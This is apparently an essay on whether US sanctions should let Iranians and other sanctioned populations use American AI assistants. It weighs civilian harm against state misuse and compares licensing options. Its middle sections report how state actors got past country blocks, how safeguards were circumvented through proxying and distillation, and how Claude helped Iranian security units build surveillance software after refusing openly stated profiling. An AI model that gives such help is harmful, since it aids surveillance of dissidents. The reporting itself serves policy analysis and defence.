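Both groups wrote before General License D-2 made some of the changes they wanted in 2022. Access Now then argued that "the burden falls on U.S. companies" to stop blocking more access than the law required.

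Some refusals also affect people outside Iran. In January 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, GoFundMe suspended two Canadian campaigns raising money for a memorial to the victims, according to EFF. GitHub closed the account of a computer science professor who taught in Canada. EFF pointed out that video from inside Iran had helped prove that a missile hit the plane, so cutting Iranians off can deprive the rest of the world of evidence too. These individual cases do not show how often such mistakes happen.

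### Counting the blocked sites

In 2024 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cited a list of 600 blocked websites as evidence that sanctions hit ordinary Iranians indiscriminately. It did not explain how the list was compiled or how blocks caused by sanctions were distinguished from other blocks. It also named GitHub among the platforms that had "shut their doors to Iranians", more than three years after GitHub reopened there under its OFAC license. The figure of 600 is therefore a rough indication at best.

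The project's study of Adobe's design software is more useful because it tries to separate the causes. The software depends on 531 web addresses. At least 40 of them, or about 8 percent, were unreachable from Iran because Amazon's cloud service refused Iranian users. The Iranian government blocked others, and some were blocked from both sides. A program can therefore fail in Iran because of a supplier the user has never heard of, even if the program's maker is willing to serve Iranians.

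It is hard to tell from technical measurements whether a website is refusing visitors because of sanctions. Websites can return a special error code, 451, when they refuse a visitor for legal reasons. *ICLab* (2019), a study based on a worldwide censorship-measurement platform, ran tests from 21 countries and found only 23 websites that used the code. Six of these cases appeared to be WordPress complying with demands from Turkey and Russia, which are unrelated to US sanctions. Other sites, including NotebookLM in the Tehran tests, send the older code 403, which gives no reason for the refusal.

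The highest estimate comes from Behzad Akbari, a deputy communications minister, who said the United States had closed 30 percent of the internet's main sites and services to Iranians. His examples included AI models, graphics tools, teaching tools and cloud services. Gooya News, which relayed the claim, gave no method for it. Akbari also runs the state company that controls Iran's international internet gateways, as Janatan Sayeh notes in the Washington Examiner's *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't* (2026), so he has an obvious interest in blaming Washington.

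### What the Iranian state does itself

On January 8, 2026, during mass protests, the Iranian government cut the country off from the global internet. A longer shutdown followed, lasting 88 days until around the end of May. Sayeh, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls it the longest in Iran's history and puts the direct loss to the economy at about $37 million a day, or $3.3 billion in all.

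No license for an AI assistant could have helped most Iranians during those months, because their requests could not leave the country. A few people still got through by paying for VPNs. Filterwatch's *The Right to Internet* (2026), a study by a group that monitors Iranian internet policy, reports VPN prices of $0.88 to $17.65 per gigabyte. At the top price, one gigabyte cost what a minimum-wage worker earned in almost 37 hours.

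The restoration was only partial. Experts warned in *'Celebrating this partial restoration is not right'* (Castro, 2026) that another cutoff would come. In *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026), users said that connections had become slower and that Instagram and TikTok were hard to reach even with a VPN. *A Fraying Connection* (Filterwatch, 2026) reports that traffic in late July was still below its level before the January shutdown.

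Iran's government can also block sites in ways that a VPN cannot bypass. On July 20 someone suspended the web address of Football 360, a popular sports site, at the national registry minutes before a live broadcast. No agency admitted responsibility. Diplomats, politicians and some journalists can get "white" SIM cards with fewer restrictions. Lawmakers have received a draft bill to tighten censorship, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

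These obstacles look much the same to a person staring at an error message, but they need different remedies.

| Obstacle | Who causes it | Could a clearer US license help? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country is offline | Iranian government | No |
| A filter blocks the site | Iranian government | Only by making it easier to supply tools that get around the filter |
| The service rejects Iranian addresses or phone numbers | The company | Yes, if the company wants Iranian users |
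| A cloud supplier rejects Iranian users of another company's product | The cloud supplier | Yes, if the supplier changes its own block |
| An Iranian bank card fails | US sanctions and cautious banks | Only with a working way to pay |

Surveys suggest that state filtering has not driven most people onto Iranian platforms. In June 2026 the Iranian Students Polling Agency interviewed 4,060 people in person for the communications ministry. Of the internet users among them, 74.4 percent used VPNs or similar tools, and 71.5 percent used foreign social media, alone or alongside Iranian platforms. Another 24 percent used only Iranian social platforms.

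A year earlier, the agency's telephone poll of 1,203 people had found 78.6 percent using such tools. Filterwatch does not take the drop as a sign of falling demand, and suggests that persistent filtering may have worn out some users. People may also hesitate to tell an interviewer at their door that they use a VPN, so the true share could be higher.

These figures weaken a simple version of the civil-society argument, in which blocked access pushes people to domestic substitutes. If most Iranians keep using Instagram when their own government blocks it, most of them probably don't switch to an Iranian substitute when an American company refuses to serve them. A VPN that opens Instagram can also hide a user's location from OpenAI. The argument is stronger for web hosting and app stores, because a VPN is a poor substitute for a service that a business or a phone needs all the time.

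Most of the harm from unsafe VPNs likewise begins with state filtering, which creates most of the demand for them. In October 2025, Iran International quoted a state research official as saying that about 61 percent of users relied on free VPNs and similar tools, and warning that these could endanger their privacy. The Stimson Center's *Internet Filtering in Iran Boosts VPN Business* reports that the government owns much of the trade. In August 2026, Mohammad Jafar Ghaempanah, an Iranian vice-president, put annual VPN sales at about $64 million and said nobody knew who was getting the money, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran Cumhurbaşkanı Yardımcısı, ülkede VPN kullanımının casusluk faaliyetlerini kolaylaştırdığını söyledi*.

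American blocks add to this harm by giving people who have no interest in Instagram a reason to buy a VPN, and by stopping people who don't use one, who were 14 percent of users in the state poll of October 2025. For everyone else, the location check is an additional nuisance, and the demand for a foreign phone number or bank card may be a more serious obstacle.

### How Iranians use AI assistants

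OpenAI has never listed Iran as a supported country, but ordinary Iranians have used ChatGPT widely. In spring 2026, during the long internet shutdown, Filterwatch interviewed 16 adults and four students aged 11 to 17 about life offline. Several said they had lost access to ChatGPT, which had been a normal part of their school, research or office work. Filterwatch chose the interviewees for variety, so the results cannot show how common these experiences were nationwide.

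Many had switched to GapGPT, an Iranian chatbot. A 17-year-old in Isfahan said most students used it because little else was available. An office worker in Tehran said it didn't offer "even a fraction" of what ChatGPT could do, and others complained about usage limits and having to pay. These accounts are the best direct evidence that people move to a domestic assistant when they lose a foreign one, but the shutdown caused the move, not OpenAI's refusal to serve Iran. Before the shutdown, the same people had evidently been getting around OpenAI's block.

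For part of 2026, a workaround by Iran's communications ministry let people open the ChatGPT app without a VPN of their own, Fars reported. Digiato's *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT سوم* (2026), an article on an Iranian technology site, adds that Iranian traffic passing through Azerbaijan had lifted that country, which has only about ten million people, to third in a world ranking of ChatGPT use.

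ChatGPT's share of the Azerbaijani market fell sharply after the workaround failed around October 20. It was 86.3 percent in September, according to Trend's *ChatGPT maintains lead in Azerbaijan's AI chatbot market* (2026). By November it was 5.83 percent, about an eleventh of the October figure, while Google's Gemini had risen from 25 to 84 percent, according to Бакинский рабочий's *Google Gemini занял почти 84% рынка ИИ-чат-ботов в Азербайджане* (2026).

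It seems more likely that many of these users were Iranians who lost ChatGPT and found a way to use Gemini than that Azerbaijanis changed their habits so completely in a few weeks. But neither newspaper mentions Iran in connection with the change, and Google does not officially offer Gemini in Iran. The figures are also market shares, so they do not show how many people were involved.

If that explanation is right, Iranian use of American assistants is large, and a company's location check can stop a lot of it overnight. Statistics based on location would also miscount Iranians. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* estimates that 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 28 percent in the United States used AI at the end of 2025. The same kind of estimate for Iran would be much less reliable, because an Iranian who connects through Baku or Dubai can appear to live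 there.

Iranians can reach an assistant through a personal VPN, a connection that friends or an employer abroad pay for, or at times a route run by their own government. They can also use a domestic chatbot, and may be able to use Chinese assistants, since US sanctions mostly do not bind the companies that make them. How many people use each option is unknown.

Much less is known about other sanctioned places. Cubans face similar refusals by American AI companies, but the Iranian figures are a poor guide to their habits because the two countries have different networks and censorship. In North Korea the government lets very few people use the global internet, so a company's refusal hardly affects ordinary civilians. Syrians' continued requests to OpenAI for access show that there is demand, but not how much.

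### What a dissident gains and risks

Iran has too many dissidents for a company to pick them out and serve them separately. In a June 2026 survey by GAMAAN, a research foundation in the Netherlands, about a quarter of respondents said they had joined the January street protests (*Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, 2026). GAMAAN estimates that this represents 14 million people. It reached its 31,450 respondents through VPN tools and weighted the sample to match the literate population. Weighting may not fully correct for differences between the views of VPN users and other Iranians, but even half of 14 million people would include many students, nurses and programmers.

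The interviews and surveys contain little about how protesters use AI, so the benefits have to be inferred from what assistants do well. Translation is the clearest benefit. A witness who writes only Persian can use an assistant to produce a readable English account for a foreign newspaper or human rights lawyer in minutes. An assistant can also transcribe recordings, sort dozens of notes by date, and explain what a criminal charge means. Medical advice from a chatbot may be better than none for an injured protester who is afraid to go to a hospital.

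Advice on digital security could also be valuable, but mistakes are dangerous. A user who asks how to remove location data from a video may get instructions that are correct in general but miss a setting on their particular phone. The user can't easily tell that the data is still there, and the police may discover it before the user does.

The legal danger grew in July 2026, when Iran's intelligence ministry published a list of "hostile" media and online figures. Anyone who sends them videos, images or information can get five to ten years in prison, according to Filterwatch's summary of the directive. Media or political work that officials consider a threat to national security can bring longer sentences or a charge of "corruption on Earth", one of the gravest in Iranian law.

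A conversation with an assistant could contain the evidence for such a case, including the witness's name, the draft and the address it was meant for. Police who seize an unlocked phone can read the saved chats, no matter who made the app. Iranian prosecutors have long used other online messages as evidence, but it is unclear whether they have used chatbot conversations.

Which company runs the assistant matters more when the police do not have the user's phone. An American company has no office in Tehran that officials can raid, and encryption normally hides the text of a chat from the network that carries it. The network's operator can still see that a person is connecting to an assistant, which was a drawback of the ministry's workaround. A chatbot company in Iran has to answer to Iranian courts and security services. Teenagers in Filterwatch's interviews already assumed that someone was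 reading their messages on Iranian apps, and one said she and her friends "talk in code now".

For a journalist who will use an assistant anyway, a foreign one is usually safer than an Iranian one, so a block that pushes the journalist toward the Iranian one does harm. For someone who would otherwise write nothing down, any assistant adds a risk. Companies could reduce that risk by deleting chats automatically and warning users in Persian about saved history, but they are unlikely to design for people they officially refuse to serve.

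Open access can also help the people who target dissidents. Bezhan reports in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* that Anthropic said it had disrupted Iranian attempts to use its models to spread propaganda and spy on dissidents and ethnic minorities. Claude has never been available in Iran, so the country block had not kept these users out.

### The right to science

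Some critics of the blocks appeal to human rights law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Jafarbeklou applied this right to the refusals users in Tehran encounter. AI models are a product of science and increasingly a tool for doing it, so a researcher who can't use them loses a benefit of science and a way to contribute to it. A country block also applies regardless of what the researcher has done or plans to do.

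The argument has limited legal force against the United States, which signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it. The treaty also binds governments, not companies, and permits some legal limits on the rights it contains. Iran did ratify it, so the clearest breach may be the Iranian government's own decision to cut its scientists off for 88 days.

It would be a stretch to claim that the right entitles a student with textbooks and a search engine to one company's chatbot. The claim is more convincing for a researcher who needs a particular code library or model to repeat a published experiment, because no textbook can replace it. Even where the right does not decide a case, it provides a sensible test of whether those who withhold a scientific tool from a whole population can explain what the restriction achieves.

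### Whether pressure on the government justifies the cost

Supporters of broad sanctions can answer that the restriction achieves something because it hurts. Sanctions are supposed to impose an economic penalty on a government for its conduct, and they cannot do that without making the country poorer. A frontier model does the work of translators, programmers and analysts at very little cost, so giving Iran free access to one relieves some of the economic pressure. A start-up that grows with its help pays taxes to the state. Each exception may look harmless, but enough of them would leave little of the embargo. If the pressure helped to end a weapons program or prevent another war, Iranian civilians might be better off in the end.

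This argument acknowledges the harm to civilians, but the Iranian government's own behavior is the best evidence against it. The government accepted losses of roughly $3.3 billion to keep its people offline for three months. A government willing to accept that loss to control information is unlikely to change its nuclear or military policy because students lack access to AI assistants. It may even welcome some of the isolation, since foreign tools help people get around its censors.

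A supporter of sanctions could reply that the government accepted such large losses because it thought its survival was at stake, and that it might still give way on other matters if its income kept falling. That is possible, but the government loses almost no income when a student cannot get help with chemistry, so the argument has to rest mainly on the effects of blocking access for businesses and state offices.

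Sanctions can also put pressure on a government without blocking civilians' access. Sayeh wants Washington to sanction the officials who run Iran's internet controls and expand satellite connections for ordinary people. As of June 2026, the Treasury had not sanctioned Akbari's company. The US has followed similar reasoning since 2010, licensing communication tools while keeping the rest of the embargo in place.

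The case for accepting civilian harm is therefore weak for the student and the journalist. They add almost nothing to the government's resources, and the journalist may weaken its control over information. The case is stronger for the start-up, whose work has economic value that the state can tax, although its employees may be among the people Washington hopes to win over. For a ministry, civilian harm is a minor consideration, and the main question is how much the block withholds from it. *End Technology and AI Access Restrictions on the People of Iran*, an online petition that names OpenAI and Anthropic, claims that the block withholds nothing from officials because they have satellite links, foreign phone numbers and dedicated connections. The petition offers no evidence and had 14 signatures, but if it is right, the block harms civilians without restricting officials.

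## Whether country blocks keep AI from sanctioned governments

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regularly publish reports on people who misuse their models. These reports are better evidence about officials' access than the petition, and they support part of its claim. People working for the Iranian state have used Claude, and Google has caught Iranian and North Korean hackers using Gemini, despite both companies' country blocks. It is much harder to tell how many other officials gave up when they were blocked, or how much more those who got through gained than they would have from other tools.

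### Iranian state users of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the most detailed evidence, covering activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases involve Iranian or Iran-linked actors. Anthropic tied two of them, the propaganda and domestic security cases, to state bodies, and was less specific about who was behind the other three.

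| Actor | Accounts | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Three state propaganda institutions | 3 | Campaign plans, manuals, invented personas and propaganda in six languages |
| Two linked domestic security units | 16 | Surveillance software and analysis of 155,216 tweets |
| An actor profiling Israelis and Jewish organizations abroad | Not stated | Gathering public information on hundreds of people, and disguising malicious software |
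| An actor tracking US naval forces | 1 | Compiling public data on ships and personnel, and designing surveillance software for Iranian state systems |
| An actor targeting people inside Iran | Free accounts in 16 one-person organizations | Malicious software and fake login pages |

One of the domestic security units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, and it used Claude to pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in Qom, built a browser add-on that looked like a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused when these units openly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it often complied when they asked for the software they needed for surveillance.

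The propaganda staff got past the country block with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then told Claude where they worked. Anthropic matched those statements to official branding in the staff's documents and to public information about the people involved. It says it found this group through its own investigations, but gives little detail about how it first noticed the other groups.

In Anthropic's view, the propaganda staff used AI to produce plans and materials that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. This saved labor, but it does not mean that the propaganda worked. Channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards circulated some of it. Anthropic described nine influence operations from many countries, and most of their content drew little or no genuine engagement.

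*AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, similarly concludes that AI sped up what Iran could already do and did not create new capabilities. It finds the clearest benefit in propaganda and notes that nobody had independently confirmed Iranian use of AI on the battlefield. In one attack on Iranian activists, the attacker had evidently used AI to work quickly, but the researchers who studied the attack thought AI had not made up for the attacker's lack of technical understanding.

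### North Korean hackers and remote workers

Google's assessment of state hackers became more serious during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as corporate recruiters, had used Gemini to research defense companies, technical jobs and salaries. An Iranian group, APT42, had used it to find email addresses, invent believable reasons for contacting people, translate, and debug malicious software. Google had not yet seen state hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

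The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that another North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check attack code. Google thought the resulting collection of attacks "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". It did not publish the number of accounts or any measurement of how much more the group achieved with AI, so outsiders have to rely on its judgment.

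OpenAI has been more cautious about naming North Korea. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes OpenAI's ban on a group of Korean-language accounts used to work on malicious software and deceptive emails. The users' language, working hours and interests fitted what researchers know about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI could not confirm who they were. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given them capabilities beyond what was already public.

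The clearest financial benefit to North Korea came from ordinary office work. North Korean IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies, and their wages help pay for the country's weapons programs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described such workers as apparently unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without AI. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 percent of their activity. Anthropic found the workers' accounts with the help of public reporting and information from other organizations.

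This case suggests that ordinary programming help matters too, not just help with hacking. Claude gave the same help it gives any junior programmer, and the harm came from who received the salary.

A block on North Korean internet addresses also does little to stop people who work elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described accounts whose activity resembled these schemes, but the company could not determine where the users were and thought some contractors might be in the United States. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OFAC sanctioned a network in North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain that helped North Korean IT workers.

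### What a leak proves

These cases prove that some users get past country blocks, but they do not show how much use the blocks prevent. Suppose a company reports finding 20 accounts run by Iranian officials. It would report the same number if the block had stopped only 5 other officials, if 4,980 others had given up at the first error message, or if 2,000 had got in and the company had noticed only 20.

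The published cases are not a fair sample either. Anthropic chose the activity it considered most notable and novel, and the Iranian propagandists it identified were easy to spot because they named their own institutions. A more careful official might never attract attention. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study covered only cases with enough detail to analyze, and a count of bans excludes the unknown number of users who escaped notice.

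The reports hardly mention ordinary government work. An official who drafts a memo through a VPN breaks the company's location rule but does nothing else that a team looking for misuse would notice. In one exception, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not name the countries.

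Determined users can evidently recover from a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that resold its service to dozens of life scientists, including some at military institutions, in regions where the company doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days. Iran's communications ministry reportedly has a workaround for ChatGPT, which suggests that the country's government can also get around a location check.

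However, when that workaround failed in October, ChatGPT use that was probably Iranian fell sharply. A block can therefore stop many people who are not determined to get around it, and some of them may be officials who want help with a memo but won't buy a foreign phone number. Propaganda and hacking units have more reason to persist and staff who can arrange access, so the block probably does more to stop casual office use than the operations that worry US officials most.

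### Models that a ministry can run itself

An official who is refused access by OpenAI may be able to use an open-weight model instead. In late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the strongest American models. That gap mattered little for translations and policy papers, because models could already do such work well.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter cuts that to seven, usually with some loss of quality. The computer also needs spare memory for the conversation. A compressed model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer, but it is less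 capable.

US export controls prevent Iran from buying H100s lawfully. But a ministry that wanted one shared assistant would need far fewer than the roughly 750 chips at which BIS's data-center rule applies, and it might get them through smugglers or rent them abroad. A student could not realistically do either, and would have to settle for a small model or one that somebody else hosts.

Running a model locally also protects a government's secrets. Anthropic could read the Iranian propagandists' conversations, identify their institutions and share what it learned with other companies. It could not have done so if they had used a model on their own computers. In another case, a consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not affect the system.

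Even so, users who could run a local model do not always choose to. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, although China's strategy for covert online campaigns emphasizes Chinese open-weight models that run locally. OpenAI could not tell why the operators preferred its model. Their choice suggests that local models were not a perfect replacement for ChatGPT, even for writing short comments and making cartoons.

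### Chinese assistants with American answers

An Iranian student can use a Chinese company's hosted assistant without special hardware if the company accepts Iranian users. The company would risk secondary sanctions if it knowingly served a blocked ministry, but it might not know that a user was an official.

Some users of Chinese assistants have received answers from American models without realizing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek forwarded some requests from people using certain coding tools, including one working with data from a Russian defense agency.

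Anthropic did not report finding Iranians among these customers. But if an Iranian official had used either service in this way, Anthropic's location check would have registered only the Chinese company's disguised account.

American capabilities can also reach Iran through distillation. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 in a campaign it attributed to Alibaba, which used the results to train several of its Qwen models. Alibaba has published many Qwen models as open weights. An Iranian ministry may therefore be able to download some of Claude's capabilities for free, without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring.

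### What a ministry and a student lose

The loss from a refusal depends on what the user can get instead. Let A be the benefit of the American assistant, S the benefit of the best substitute, and p the chance that the user gets past the block anyway. The expected loss is:

(1 − p) × (A − S)

A is 100 for every user, so S and the loss are percentages of the benefit that user would have had. The other figures in the table are invented to show how the comparison works.

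| User | Chance of getting past the block | Value of substitute | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry with its own large open-weight model | 50% | 85 | 7.5 |
| Student with only a weak domestic chatbot | 50% | 40 | 30 |
| Student with a good Chinese assistant | 50% | 85 | 7.5 |

In the first comparison, the student loses four times as large a share of the benefit as the ministry does. Both face the same block, but the ministry has the budget and technicians to set up a good substitute. Iranians' complaints about the domestic chatbot GapGPT during the 2026 shutdown make a low figure for the student plausible.

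If a good Chinese assistant is available, the student loses no more than the ministry, and the block does little to either. If the ministry could not get enough chips and had to use the same weak chatbot as the student, its loss would also rise to 30. Refusing officials access to American assistants therefore hurts them more when export controls also keep them from running a good model of their own.

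The table does not show whose loss matters more. An American official might accept a large loss for many students to impose a small one on a ministry that plans weapons purchases. That trade is hard to defend for routine memos, because the ministry would finish them anyway, perhaps a little later. The North Korean IT workers are a harder case, since even ordinary help can earn money for a government. But most of them could probably have kept their jobs with a substitute worth 85.

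### Hacking and the strongest models

Blocking access to the strongest models matters more if they can do things that weaker substitutes cannot do at all. A slightly weaker model can still produce a usable translation, but it may miss the one security flaw that would let an attacker in. The substitute might then be nearly useless for security work.

AI already seems to matter this much in hacking. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first attack code it had seen that exploited a previously unknown flaw and had apparently been developed with AI. The attackers were criminals, and Google did not think they had used Gemini. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents could rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

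Except for one distillation case, none of the misuse Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. State hackers might achieve considerably more with those models. If open-weight models catch up within months, keeping the strongest models from hackers only delays the danger, but software companies can use the delay to find and fix flaws first.

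The evidence is a good argument for restricting dangerous capabilities, but a weaker one for blocking whole countries. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards obstructed them. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. Meanwhile, users in blocked countries kept reaching the generally available models.

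Suppose a state hacking unit has an 80 percent chance of getting past a country block, and its substitute is worth 40 where the model is worth 100. By the same formula, its expected loss from the block is 20 percent of 60, or 12. If the company instead gives the model only to approved customers, and the unit has no chance of approval, the loss rises to 60. A student who wants help with chemistry loses nothing from that restriction as long as ordinary models remain open.

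### The value of bans and friction

A country block that users can evade can still make a state user's work slower and less reliable. After a ban, an operator needs a new identity, phone number and payment method, and may lose saved instructions and conversations. Repeated bans could seriously disrupt a team that depends on Claude every day.

Location rules also let a company act when the content alone is hard to judge. Anthropic banned two researchers in unsupported regions who were using Claude to study or redesign toxins. The work had possible medical uses, and the company's biological safety filter had let most of it through, as designed. Anthropic banned at least one of the researchers for evading its regional limits, and it did not claim either intended harm.

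Skilled groups limit the effect of bans by spreading their work across accounts and models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group using software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, so losing one account hardly interrupts the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation.

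Supporters of country blocks can also argue that offering service in Iran would give state users better cover. At present, any connection that appears to come from Iran is grounds for suspicion. If a company served the country, a security unit could connect openly and blend in with hundreds of thousands of students and programmers. It could also create many accounts more easily, because each would need only an Iranian phone number.

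The block also makes state operators harder to spot, because ordinary Iranians have to hide their location too. Suppose a million ordinary Iranians and 1,000 state operators use an assistant. If everyone needs a VPN, about 0.1 percent of the VPN users work for the state. If the company opens the service and 90 percent of the ordinary users connect directly while every operator still uses a VPN, that share rises to about 1 percent. VPN use would then be a much more useful warning sign, though a company would still need other evidence before banning anyone.

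If Anthropic served Iran, operators there might also stop hiding their location, which would remove a warning sign. But connecting from an office in Tehran could expose the office's network address, which might help a company link accounts that now appear to be in different countries. Anthropic can already require suspicious accounts to verify their users' identities. An ordinary Iranian could pass that check with a genuine Iranian document, which is of little use while Iran is unsupported.

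## Possible rules for access compared

The US government could keep its current rules on AI assistants, widen access or ban it completely. The five options below cover most of that range. They are written for Iran, which is subject to the most detailed rules of any country under comprehensive sanctions.

1. Present position. OFAC gives no guidance on AI. A company that wants to serve Iranians relies on its own reading of section 560.540, and OFAC presumptively denies specific licenses for anything outside that section.
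2. Information rule. OFAC treats every answer in a chat as exempt informational material, whether it is text, an image or sound, and stops asking whether the work was "fully created" beforehand. The exemption applies to every reader, including officials and blocked persons. Programming interfaces and agents' tasks remain services.
3. Consumer license. OFAC permits free and paid chat assistants that a company offers to the public on standard terms. The Iranian government and other blocked persons may not use them, even for free. Programming interfaces and agents stay under the present rules.
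4. Tiered license. OFAC permits ordinary help, such as translation, tutoring and routine programming, through a chat page or a programming interface. Officials may use only free public versions, and other blocked persons may use none. The company withholds functions that find security flaws or assist dangerous biological work, or offers them only to approved users.
5. Full bar. No US company may let anyone in Iran use a model that it hosts, and section 560.540 no longer applies to AI.

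The consumer license is stricter than the current rules in one respect. Iranian officials are now allowed to use free public communication services, which probably include free chatbots, and the consumer license would end that.

### Who has proposed them

The present position has no obvious advocate, because it results from OFAC's silence. The closest thing to a proposal for the information rule is Legion LegalTech's June 2026 lawsuit, in which the company argued that Anthropic's models and their answers were informational materials. But Legion wanted its own access back and was not asking OFAC to open chatbots to Iranians. Taylor's 2012 argument did concern users in embargoed countries, but it was about social networks.

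Several groups have asked for something like the consumer license. Nine organizations called for a broader General License D-1 in a letter published by the Public Affairs Alliance of Iranian Americans (PAAIA). EFF asked the Treasury to update that license and give technology companies guidance. Only one of these requests, the online petition *End Technology and AI Access Restrictions on the People of Iran*, is about AI.

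The closest existing law is the EU's ban, adopted on October 23, 2025, on AI services to the Russian government and to organizations established in Russia. The ban took effect on November 25 (Ashurst, 2025). According to Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025), these services include access to models for training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and inference (running a model to get answers). The ban applies whether the customer connects through a programming interface or a cloud platform (Squire Patton Boggs, *EU Sanctions Update*, 2026).

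The EU ban covers the Russian government and Russian organizations, so a French company cannot offer its chatbot even to a private Russian start-up. The ban does not mention private individuals, so the company may apparently still serve a Russian student. Companies can distinguish individuals from organizations more easily than private users from government ones, because business customers usually identify themselves. But this rule also cuts off independent newspapers and charities that have registered as organizations.

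The European Commission (2026) adds that a Russian company's subsidiary in the EU may not pass these services on to its parent. The subsidiary can apparently remain a customer, but Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude it. A summary by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2033* (2025), could make the ban seem wider than it is, because it describes a ban on offering AI and other services "to Russia". A company that relied on that description might block students too.

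Nobody appears to have proposed the tiered license for a sanctioned country, although parts of it exist. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. OFAC already limits the computing power of laptops for Iran. Its section 560.540, as printed in the Federal Register, also permits ordinary internet connections but excludes commercial-grade ones, such as dedicated lines with guaranteed quality.

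No one appears to publicly support a full bar either. Lutnick's order of June 12 came close to one for two models, but it covered foreigners everywhere, not just those in sanctioned countries. In practice, the country blocks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google maintain already resemble a full bar.

### The five users under each rule

The table shows what a company could lawfully provide, not what it would choose to provide.

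| User | Present position | Information rule | Consumer license | Tiered license | Full bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student learning chemistry | Probably permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Journalist translating and checking a document | Translation permitted; checking probably permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Start-up using a paid interface | Probably permitted for communication products only | Same as now | Same as now | Permitted for ordinary products | Forbidden |
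| Ministry employee drafting papers | Probably permitted if free | Permitted, free or paid | Forbidden | Permitted if free | Forbidden |
| User of a security agent | Probably not permitted | Probably not permitted | Probably not permitted | Approved users only | Forbidden |

A court could still find that some answers are exempt information and that OFAC therefore cannot forbid them under a full bar.

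### What civilians and governments would gain

For the student and the journalist, there is little difference between the information rule, the consumer license and the tiered license. Each would replace "probably permitted" with a clear permission, which would help only if companies then opened their services. The start-up would gain most from the tiered license, because it could build a payroll product as well as a translation app, and its supplier would not have to decide which of the start-up's features counted as communication.

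The information rule would give the Iranian government the most access. A ministry could buy subscriptions for its whole staff, and the Revolutionary Guards could use a chatbot lawfully. The practical benefit would often be small, since a ministry can run a good open-weight model for routine papers. Still, the Treasury, which is trying to cut "every remaining economic lifeline" Iran has, would find it hard to defend an American company that sold chat accounts to the Guards.

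A consumer license would formally exclude officials but could do little to stop a ministry employee from opening a private account. Staff at Iranian propaganda institutions reached Claude even though Anthropic blocked the whole country. The exclusion would give a company clear grounds to close such an account once it learned who was using it, but a company can already do this under its own terms of service.

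The tiered license has a different weakness, because state users can do harm with ordinary help. The North Korean IT workers whom Anthropic described mostly wanted help with websites and apps, which would fall in the open tier. The work of the Iranian security unit that built a browser add-on disguised as a prayer-times tool might also fall in that tier. Limits on dangerous functions would therefore have to be combined with the ban on serving security agencies. There is also little reason to extend the license to North Korea, where few civilians could use it.

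A full ban would deny officials some casual help, but they have better ways around it than students do. After the US and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the Iranian authorities kept international connectivity at about 1 percent of normal. The Middle East Quarterly (2026), a journal of the think tank Middle East Forum, reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi still gave CBS a live interview over Zoom. Officials with that kind of connection could probably reach a chatbot through another country.

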